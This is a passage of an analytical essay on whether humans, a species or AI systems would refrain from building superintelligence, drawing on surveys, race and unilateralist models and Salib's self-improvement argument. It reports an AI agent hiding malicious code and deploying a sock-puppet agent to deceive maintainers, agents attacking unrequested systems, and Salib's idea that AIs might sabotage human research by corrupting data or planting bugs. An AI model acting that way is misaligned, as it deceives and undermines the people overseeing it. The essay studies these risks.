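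A newer and larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named an existential risk. This is compatible with the earlier result, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But together the two results suggest that most researchers acknowledge the danger when asked and don't think about it much otherwise.

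Some AI experts have hardly studied the arguments about AI's dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Their unfamiliarity may explain their lack of concern, or they may see no reason to read about a danger they think is small.

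Researchers can also start to worry late in their careers. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and he was not sure of the answer.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano has thought about the danger for much longer. He helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In an explanation quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he says that after a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the important decisions, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one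 person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip".

A few days later, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano in *Paul Christiano* and asked about the risk in the next year alone. Christiano said it was more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and that without a slowdown there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year.

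He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example he gave from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to complete a task. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done and used a second agent, posing as a user, to persuade them that the request was reasonable. Failures like this provide feedback because people survive them and can learn from them, but they may reveal little about how a far more capable system would fail.

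Other very able people think Christiano is badly wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to less than 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks. The estimates don't all refer to the same outcome, but different definitions can't explain such a large gap. At least one of these two experts must be very wrong, so expertise doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

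If LeCun is right, the refraining argument also fails because a being can foresee a danger only if the danger exists. A more intelligent being might investigate and correctly conclude that building a superintelligence is safe.

The evidence from humans shows only a loose connection between skill at building AI and worry about the consequences. A defender can point out that none of these researchers has built a superintelligence. They may not be capable of it, and a being that was might see the danger much more clearly than they do. That prediction could be right, but nobody has observed such a being.

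### Why an informed being might build anyway

Many people who see the danger continue to build AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to slow AI development, but did not call for a halt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

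Someone who believes this could have several reasons to build, most obviously the size of the benefits. Chalmers mentions a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty as possible benefits, alongside the end of the human race as a possible danger. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but according to AI Impacts, nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad ones.

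A builder may also believe that it can make the superintelligence safe, and it will build just as readily if that belief is wrong. The belief could easily be wrong. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution on the way to superintelligence.

Others think a better successor would be worth having even if it replaced its makers. Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) describes intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, which would eventually go their own way while humans faded out. Richard Sutton has argued that people should prepare for such a succession rather than resist it. Most people find this outcome appalling, but Moravec and Sutton favor it even though they understand what AI might become.

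The last reason to build superintelligence is that everyone alive is going to die anyway. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

This reasoning can lead two people to opposite choices even if they agree about all the facts. Suppose two builders, aged 70 and 30, each expect to live to 80. They agree that a superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone at once and a 50 percent chance of letting everyone live to 110. Each builder cares only about how many years she has left. If *R* is the number of years she has left without a superintelligence, *S* is the number if it goes well and *p* is the risk, she should build if

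(1 − *p*) × *S* > *R*

which is the same as

*p* < 1 − *R*/*S*

| | Builder aged 70 | Builder aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Years left without a superintelligence | 10 | 50 |
| Years left if it goes well | 40 | 80 |
| Expected years left if she builds | 20 | 40 |
| Highest risk worth taking | 75% | 37.5% |
| Choice | Build | Refrain |

Neither builder has made a mistake, and more intelligence would not change the older one's answer. She is being selfish, but the refraining argument is about all intelligent beings, whether or not they are selfish.

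A builder who cares about future generations has far more to lose. Suppose she values the human future at 1,000 without a superintelligence, 1,010 with one, and 0 if humanity dies out. She should then accept an extinction risk of at most about 1 percent. If the risk is 10 percent, she should refrain. But if safety research later cuts it to half a percent, building has an expected value of about 1,005, and she should go ahead. Her reasons for caution therefore support waiting until building is safer much better than they support never building.

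Christiano thinks AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He admits that few people share this view, but a more general wish to slow down is common. In a new survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

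### Intelligence and aims

The two builders in the example differ in age, but they could also have had entirely different aims. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final aim, meaning something a being wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A highly intelligent being could devote itself to curing disease or to counting blades of grass. Field reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in Toronto when he said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things.

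The idea owes a lot to Hume, who thought that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. If he was right, beings able to build a superintelligence could understand exactly what the superintelligence would do to everyone else and not mind.

The main objection is that some aims are mistaken, and that a sufficiently intelligent being would notice this. Immanuel Kant held that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so a fully rational being would recognise them and have a motive to obey them. On this view, a mind that could design a superintelligence but saw nothing wrong with risking everyone's life would have failed to understand something, and so would not be fully rational even if it were a very good engineer.

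This objection works only if there are moral truths that intelligence can discover, and discovering them is enough to change what a being wants. The second condition seems doubtful. People sometimes fully understand that an action is wrong and don't care, and it is hard to see what further reasoning would make them care. A Kantian can reply that such people don't really understand, but that makes caring part of what "understanding" means, and a being could be extremely capable without understanding in that sense.

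Even if the objection succeeds, it may not help the refraining argument. An intelligent being might discover that it ought to give equal weight to everyone's interests, including those of minds that don't exist yet. It could then conclude that it has a duty to create a superintelligence, if that mind would have a much better life than its makers or do much more good. To rule this out, a defender of the argument would have to show both what morality requires and that intelligent beings do it.

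The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that any actual builder has strange aims. Human builders mostly want familiar things, such as health and a future for their children. The thesis still refutes the claim that any sufficiently intelligent being must refrain from building a superintelligence.

A defender can accept the thesis and appeal to instrumental convergence instead. Whatever a being wants, it will usually do better if it stays alive and in control. A superintelligence with other aims could take that control away, so builders who agree about nothing else might all have the same reason not to build one. This argument is much better than one that relies on shared morality, and it probably covers most possible aims. But it doesn't cover a builder who cares more about the existence of a greater mind than about its own survival, one who has only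 a few years to live, or one who is confident that the superintelligence will share its aims.

### Acting on the judgement

The refraining argument also assumes that a sufficiently intelligent being does what it has most reason to do. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues similarly that nobody willingly chooses what they know to be worse, so what looks like weakness of will is really ignorance. Aristotle objected that this contradicts how people plainly behave. A doctor who smokes may know the risks better than any of her patients, and more information about them won't make her quit.

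Intelligence could make self-control easier. A clever smoker might foresee the temptation and leave her cigarettes at home, and a clever builder might destroy its designs before it could change its mind. But the builder would still have to decide to do that, and keep to the decision while working on a problem it found fascinating.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes researchers who expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon, but who seem to live as they did before. An observer can't easily tell whether they are failing to act on their beliefs or have reached a different judgement about what to do. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has said he thinks the chance of human extinction within a decade is greater than 10 percent. Staying in his job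 would be consistent with that view if he thinks the danger would be greater without his work.

Jacob Coxon is a clearer example of someone who saw the danger, judged it too great and stopped. Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes, Coxon wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of 2030, and that neither company was acting responsibly. No single researcher was building a superintelligence alone, though, and both companies went on training new models after Coxon left.

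## Whether a species can hold back

The companies could carry on without Coxon because other people were able and willing to do the work. A species consists of many people, companies and governments, and it builds a superintelligence if a single able group goes ahead, even if everyone else foresees the danger and objects. People who claim that an intelligent species would refrain from building one are treating the species as a single agent that weighs the danger and decides.

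### One optimist is enough

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and releases the particles, cooling the planet by almost a degree. They call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

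Suppose that 20 groups can build a superintelligence, that doing so would be a mistake, and that each group has an independent 5 percent chance of judging the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If each group independently had a 5 percent chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be 23 percent with five groups and over 99 percent with a hundred. To keep the total risk from 20 groups down to 5 percent, each group's chance would have to be about 0.26 percent.

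In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each group's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, each group has a 16 percent chance of thinking the value is positive. With four such groups, there is about an even chance that at least one goes ahead. If the true value is −3, the chance is less than 3 percent even with 20 groups. The curse is therefore worst when a project is harmful but not obviously so. The danger of superintelligence is not obvious, since experts such as Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree widely about it.

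This can happen even if none of the groups is selfish or biased. Condorcet showed that adding independent judges who are usually right makes a majority decision more reliable. But when any judge can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, and that judge tends to be further off as the number of judges grows.

AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors aren't independent. If all 20 groups always agreed, the risk would be 5 percent, the same as for one group. But groups can also change their minds. If 20 groups decided again each year, with new and independent errors, they would have 100 chances to make the mistake in five years.

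### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. One is for groups to share their evidence and reasoning, which may settle the disagreement. This doesn't help if the groups can't identify one another, if the evidence is dangerous to share, or if they still disagree afterwards.

If a group is about to do something that others could have done but chose not to, it should also consider that it may have made the largest error in estimating the project's value. Suppose that the true values of projects follow a normal distribution around 0, with the same spread as the errors. If only one group is able to act, it should act on any positive estimate. If two groups are able to act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if there are four, each should wait for an estimate above 1.

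The last remedy is for the groups to decide collectively, even if some still think the decision is wrong. If the 20 groups in the example decided by majority vote, the chance that they would choose to build would be about one in two billion. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen group decide for all 20 would reduce the risk from 64 percent to 5 percent.

A vote only among those able to build a superintelligence is tilted towards building, because it leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but chose not to because they thought the project was a bad idea. AI companies may have this problem, since someone who thinks nobody should build a superintelligence is less likely to spend years learning how. Any vote also depends on the losers accepting the result. Even if national laws bind the losers within each country, the nation with the most favourable view may still go ahead.

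One objection is that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that extra boldness helped. Even if mavericks did more good than harm in the past, a society can learn from a maverick's mistake only if it survives it.

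### A race in which everyone knows the danger

The unilateralist's curse affects even groups that care only about the common good. Rivals also have a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

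Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team might have won anyway, and then it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. This costs it ε/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

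*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*

so

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, teams take full precautions. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, *s* is 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. Similar calculations give the other results for a μ of 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 20% |
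| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Each team in this model knows exactly how dangerous its AI would be, yet the risk of disaster is still at least 60 percent when five bitter rivals compete. Knowing the danger is not enough to prevent disaster if each team expects the others to neglect safety.

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, because they have to allow for the possibility that they are already winning. A team that knows it has little skill can win only by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. Still, knowing everyone's skill can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if all skills are public and 78 percent if they are private.

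AI companies still have reason to share some information. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement, and an agreement could take them out of the race altogether. Merging teams or reducing the enmity between them would usually help too.

The model leaves out the option of not building at all. When Chalmers spoke at West Point, the US Army's military academy, he and his audience of cadets and staff discussed whether the US government might prevent the creation of human-level or greater AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. One conversation is weak evidence about what a government would do, but the reasoning is common, and it appeals most to people who take the power of superintelligence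 seriously.

Although a single builder can refrain from creating a superintelligence just by not wanting to build one, a species can usually refrain only if its unwilling members also stop the willing ones. They do this by creating what Chalmers calls situational defeaters, circumstances in which the willing members can't build.

### When people have held back

People have sometimes held back. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines. It was probably easier to maintain because only a small number of laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and scientists wanted to publish their findings. The pause also lasted only months,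 and no industry yet relied on the technique. The research then resumed, so this example doesn't show that people can give up a technology permanently.

Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, after 277 attempts, and researchers in China cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has shown that they cloned a person. Dozens of countries ban human reproductive cloning, but people also have little reason to try it. Few want a cloned child, most infertile couples have better options, and the technique would put mother and child at serious risk.

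Most scientists agreed that it was too early to edit the genes of human embryos and let them develop into children, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A court sent him to prison for three years. The agreement failed as the unilateralist's curse predicts, because one person with the ability to break it disagreed with it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror life, organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and so spread largely unchecked. Some of the scientists had themselves been working towards mirror cells. They thought that making such bacteria was at least a decade away, so they gave up little by abandoning the goal. It is too early to call this a success,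 but it shows that researchers can change course because of a danger nobody has experienced.

Nuclear weapons are the most important case in which restraint failed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could cause an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in his colleagues. Bostrom and his coauthors credit this with triggering Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat, but the project continued.

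In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of leading scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

| Technology | Who was able | Could rivals see the work? | Gain from going first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories | Mostly | A few months' lead | Paused, then resumed |
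| Human cloning | Probably many laboratories | Partly | Small | No known case |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Mostly | Small so far | Too early to tell |
| Atomic bomb | A few governments | No | Possibly victory in a war | Built |

Very few governments could have built an atomic bomb in the 1940s, but that wasn't enough to stop one from being built. It seems to have mattered more that the gain was huge and that no government could see what its rivals were doing.

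*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) cites limits on nuclear technology as evidence that humanity can decide not to build superintelligence. These limits have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, although many more could have built the weapons. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants, and instruments can detect tests. But the limits came after the first bombs, and they mainly restrict who else may have them. A superintelligence could be catastrophic the first time anyone builds one, so the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, is the better comparison.

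### Slowing down in 2026

AI has few leading developers, but the gains from going first are very large. In June 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed some releases or paused some training, but neither had stopped, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

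In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for the whole industry to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company, joint limits among companies in democracies, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

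Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells AI chips, had dissented two days earlier. At the end of the month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

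*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes that the law should require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit the pace of AI development. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

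Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that the delay is substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

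The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this is slightly too low, but the effect is small because research continues during the delay. A 14-day wait for every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

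These forecasts are very uncertain, but they are far below the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, rather than to delay capabilities. That work could be worthwhile even if progress elsewhere hardly slowed.

### Why no company stops alone

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the right response is to stop the car. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices, because leading also pushes those others to race.

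RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic. He argues that if AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60 percent chance when only its rivals do, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone.

This is the West Point argument again, but it is an argument only against stopping alone. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance of a good outcome if everyone waits until the technology is safer. A company that cares only about the outcome would then prefer to wait if it knew its rivals were waiting too. It would race only because it couldn't be sure that they were. Embedded evaluators could help by letting companies check that others are keeping an agreement to wait. They would help less if companies also wanted the profit or power that comes from winning, since each could then gain by breaking the agreement.

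Many critics doubt that Anthropic's motives are so pure. On 18 November, before the training delay became public, the non-profit Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also point out that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February. The signatories include both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

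A law could bind every company in a country at once. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will become 32 times as long in that time.

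US law would not bind developers in China, who are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, according to Amodei. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, far longer than this lead. He would pause AI research now and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, the United States would resume if China proved determined to race, but only as fast as it had to.

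Countries would need some way to check that others were keeping such an agreement. Aguirre proposes limits on the computation that anyone may use to train or run AI, which governments could enforce because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. Policing AI would then be more like policing uranium enrichment, which needs equipment that inspectors can find, than policing gene editing, which one researcher can do in an ordinary laboratory. But Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability sixfold each year. If that continues, a limit on training would have to fall at the same rate to keep that ability out of reach.

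## Whether an AI would refuse to build its successor

AI systems already do much of the work of building better ones. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Fortune (2026), although it could not yet build a successor without people directing the process. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark sees a better than 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. If that happens, the refraining argument would apply to AI as well as to people. An AI able to create a more capable successor might see that the successor would endanger what it cares about, and decline to build it.

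Chalmers suggested in 2010 that AI+ systems, which are more intelligent than any human, might not want to create successors, either because people designed them not to or because they are intelligent enough to realize that successors are not in their interests. He thinks such "motivational defeaters" are the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion, ahead of disasters and resource shortages, but that it is far from obvious that anything will prevent one.

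He also considers the reply that a single AI+ would be enough to start the explosion if it greatly valued creating a more intelligent system. He thinks this may well be right if that AI+ is the first, but that other AI+ systems may be able to stop it if it comes later.

People could deliberately make an AI reluctant to build its successor. Chalmers suggests giving the first AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, so that people can study each generation before they allow the next. People would then supply the foresight, and the AI would only need to have the aversion. The refraining argument depends on the stronger claim that an AI would work out for itself that it should stop.

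### Salib's argument

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, makes the most detailed case that AI systems would do this. His argument has four steps:

1. A more capable AI with different aims would threaten the AI that built it, for the same reasons that it would threaten humans.
2. An AI that has only just become able to improve itself cannot ensure that its successor will share its aims.
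3. Such an AI is able to understand both of these facts.
4. So it will not build a successor until it can align one.

Salib writes about an AI's fears and reasons, but his argument requires only that the AI act as if it had them.

The second step may hold even if an AI can train its successor with a copy of the scoring rule that developers used to train it. Such a rule is more precise than human aims, but copying it could still give the two AIs conflicting goals. Suppose developers trained an AI to make paper clips and rewarded it only for the clips it made itself. A successor trained with the same rule would be rewarded only for its own clips, so it would compete with the first AI for metal.

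The two systems could share a single score instead, but a trained system may have learned to pursue something that usually went along with a high score rather than the score itself. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and in training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, although half were useless.

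The paper-clip AI might similarly have come to value bending metal into clips. Its successor, trained on the same score, might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting instead. The score would go up, but from the first AI's point of view the successor would be wasting metal. To pass on its real aims, the first AI would have to find them among its billions of weights, and AI systems are no better than people at reading those weights.

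This part of the argument seems right about current methods. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that proofs about preserving goals cover idealized agents, and that it is still an open question how to preserve goals when language models repeatedly revise the process that improves them. Even an AI that could state its goals exactly would face the Löbian obstacle if it insisted on a proof that its successor was trustworthy.

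### Which ability comes first

Whether an AI would refuse to build its successor depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor. Salib goes through the possible orders.

| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Danger to humans at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
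| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks an AI will most probably see the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and only later be able to align a successor. To improve itself deliberately, an AI has to know that it has aims and that a more capable system might pursue aims in unexpected ways. That knowledge is enough to see the risk, but self-improvement also takes expertise in machine learning. Alignment should be harder still, because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right aims. People fit this pattern, since most can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can improve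 the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while once AI reaches roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Humans would then have a chance to solve alignment before the AIs did.

The ranking is plausible for an AI that sets out to improve itself. But an AI can also do research on AI because somebody asked it to, without considering how the result will affect its own aims. An agent asked to make a program run faster will usually just try to make it faster, even if the program will train the agent's replacement. Salib calls such systems a serious danger but says they are not self-improving in the relevant sense. That definition is reasonable, but it leaves out the way AI companies use AI in their research.

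The foresight threshold requires an AI not only to understand the danger but also to be motivated by it. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain why an AI might have reason to fear a more capable one, but a model can give that explanation when asked and never act on it.

If Salib is right about the order in which these abilities arrive, an AI will for a time be able to build a successor and see the danger, but not yet remove it. Like any builder that can eventually make the result safe, it then has reason to delay but not to stop permanently. Suppose an AI can improve itself once it reaches 100 on an invented scale of ability, and can align a successor at 130. If people go on improving it by 10 points a year without its help, it will refuse for three years. If it can align a successor at 105, it will refuse for only six months.

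People may be in danger once an AI learns to align a successor, because it could then give the successor its own aims, which may not be human ones. Salib's hope that humans would solve alignment first is also doubtful, since a human-level AI could run as thousands of copies working continuously.

### Safer ways to improve

An AI might avoid Salib's problem by changing itself a little at a time instead of building a separate system. It could test each change and keep backups, much as people learn new skills without worrying that they will become someone else. Salib replies that further training can alter an AI's aims whether or not the result counts as the same AI. Backups don't help if the changed version controls them, because it will prefer its new aims. An unchanged copy could keep control and check each new version, but it might miss a change in aims. If each of 100 small changes has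 an independent 1 percent chance of altering the AI's aims unnoticed, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

Some improvements hardly affect an AI's aims. An AI could run on faster chips, or make thousands of exact copies of itself and delete each one after it finishes a task. Salib thinks that better hardware is a limited and fairly safe improvement, and that people might notice if an AI started building a chip factory. He adds that greater speed alone could change a system's priorities. A human mind running thousands of times faster than normal would find the physical world unbearably slow and might come to want different things.

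Copies might also become rivals. If an AI wants to maximize the amount of metal that it bends itself, a copy with the same kind of aim will compete with it for metal. Salib expects aims like this to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. Even so, almost any AI could find some safe use for a thousand copies of itself. By running faster and copying itself, an AI could probably become much more effective without first solving alignment, and it could then use the extra capacity to work on alignment.

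An AI with simple aims may find it easier to build a successor that shares them. It is easier to check that a successor wants as many paper clips as possible than that it cares about fairness, friendship and everything else people value. If so, the AIs with the least human aims would have the least reason to put off building a successor, though they are the ones people would most want to refrain. The simplicity of an AI's aims matters less if developers produce AI by training, since even a simple aim may be hard to find in the weights.

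Alignment might also be only slightly too hard for people, but solvable by a somewhat more capable AI. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, which makes Salib's argument in brief, allows for this exception. Salib replies that if alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, because they can already improve AI. This counters the claim that alignment is easy, but alignment could still be slightly too hard for people.

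Some AIs may not care what happens to their aims, or may wrongly believe that they have solved alignment. As with human builders, one such AI is enough to create a successor unless the others can stop it. Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate to stop it, and might even prevent people from building more capable AI by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code.

### The symmetry test

Salib's premises describe people as well as AI. People can improve AI, many of them see the danger, and they cannot yet align a superintelligence. Seeing the danger has not stopped people from improving AI, so anyone who expects AIs to refuse has to identify a difference between AIs and people that would make AIs more likely to hold back.

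AIs might differ from human developers in having better judgement. Some people build AI because they doubt that it is dangerous. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that if the danger is real, AIs will become surer of it as they learn to think more clearly, while human abilities stay the same. This is a good reason to expect AIs to make fewer mistakes. But many of the people building AI already take the danger seriously, and better judgement would not remove their other reasons for going ahead.

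AIs might also find it easier to cooperate. Salib suggests that they could show one another their code or predict what exact copies of themselves will do, and that the first AI able to improve itself would have no rival AIs to coordinate with. He thinks the situation may be a stag hunt, in which each party prefers to hold back as long as the others do. If so, the AIs need only trust one another to cooperate. But an AI would learn little from reading another's code if nobody can interpret its weights, and the first AI able to improve itself would still have to deal with the people at rival companies.

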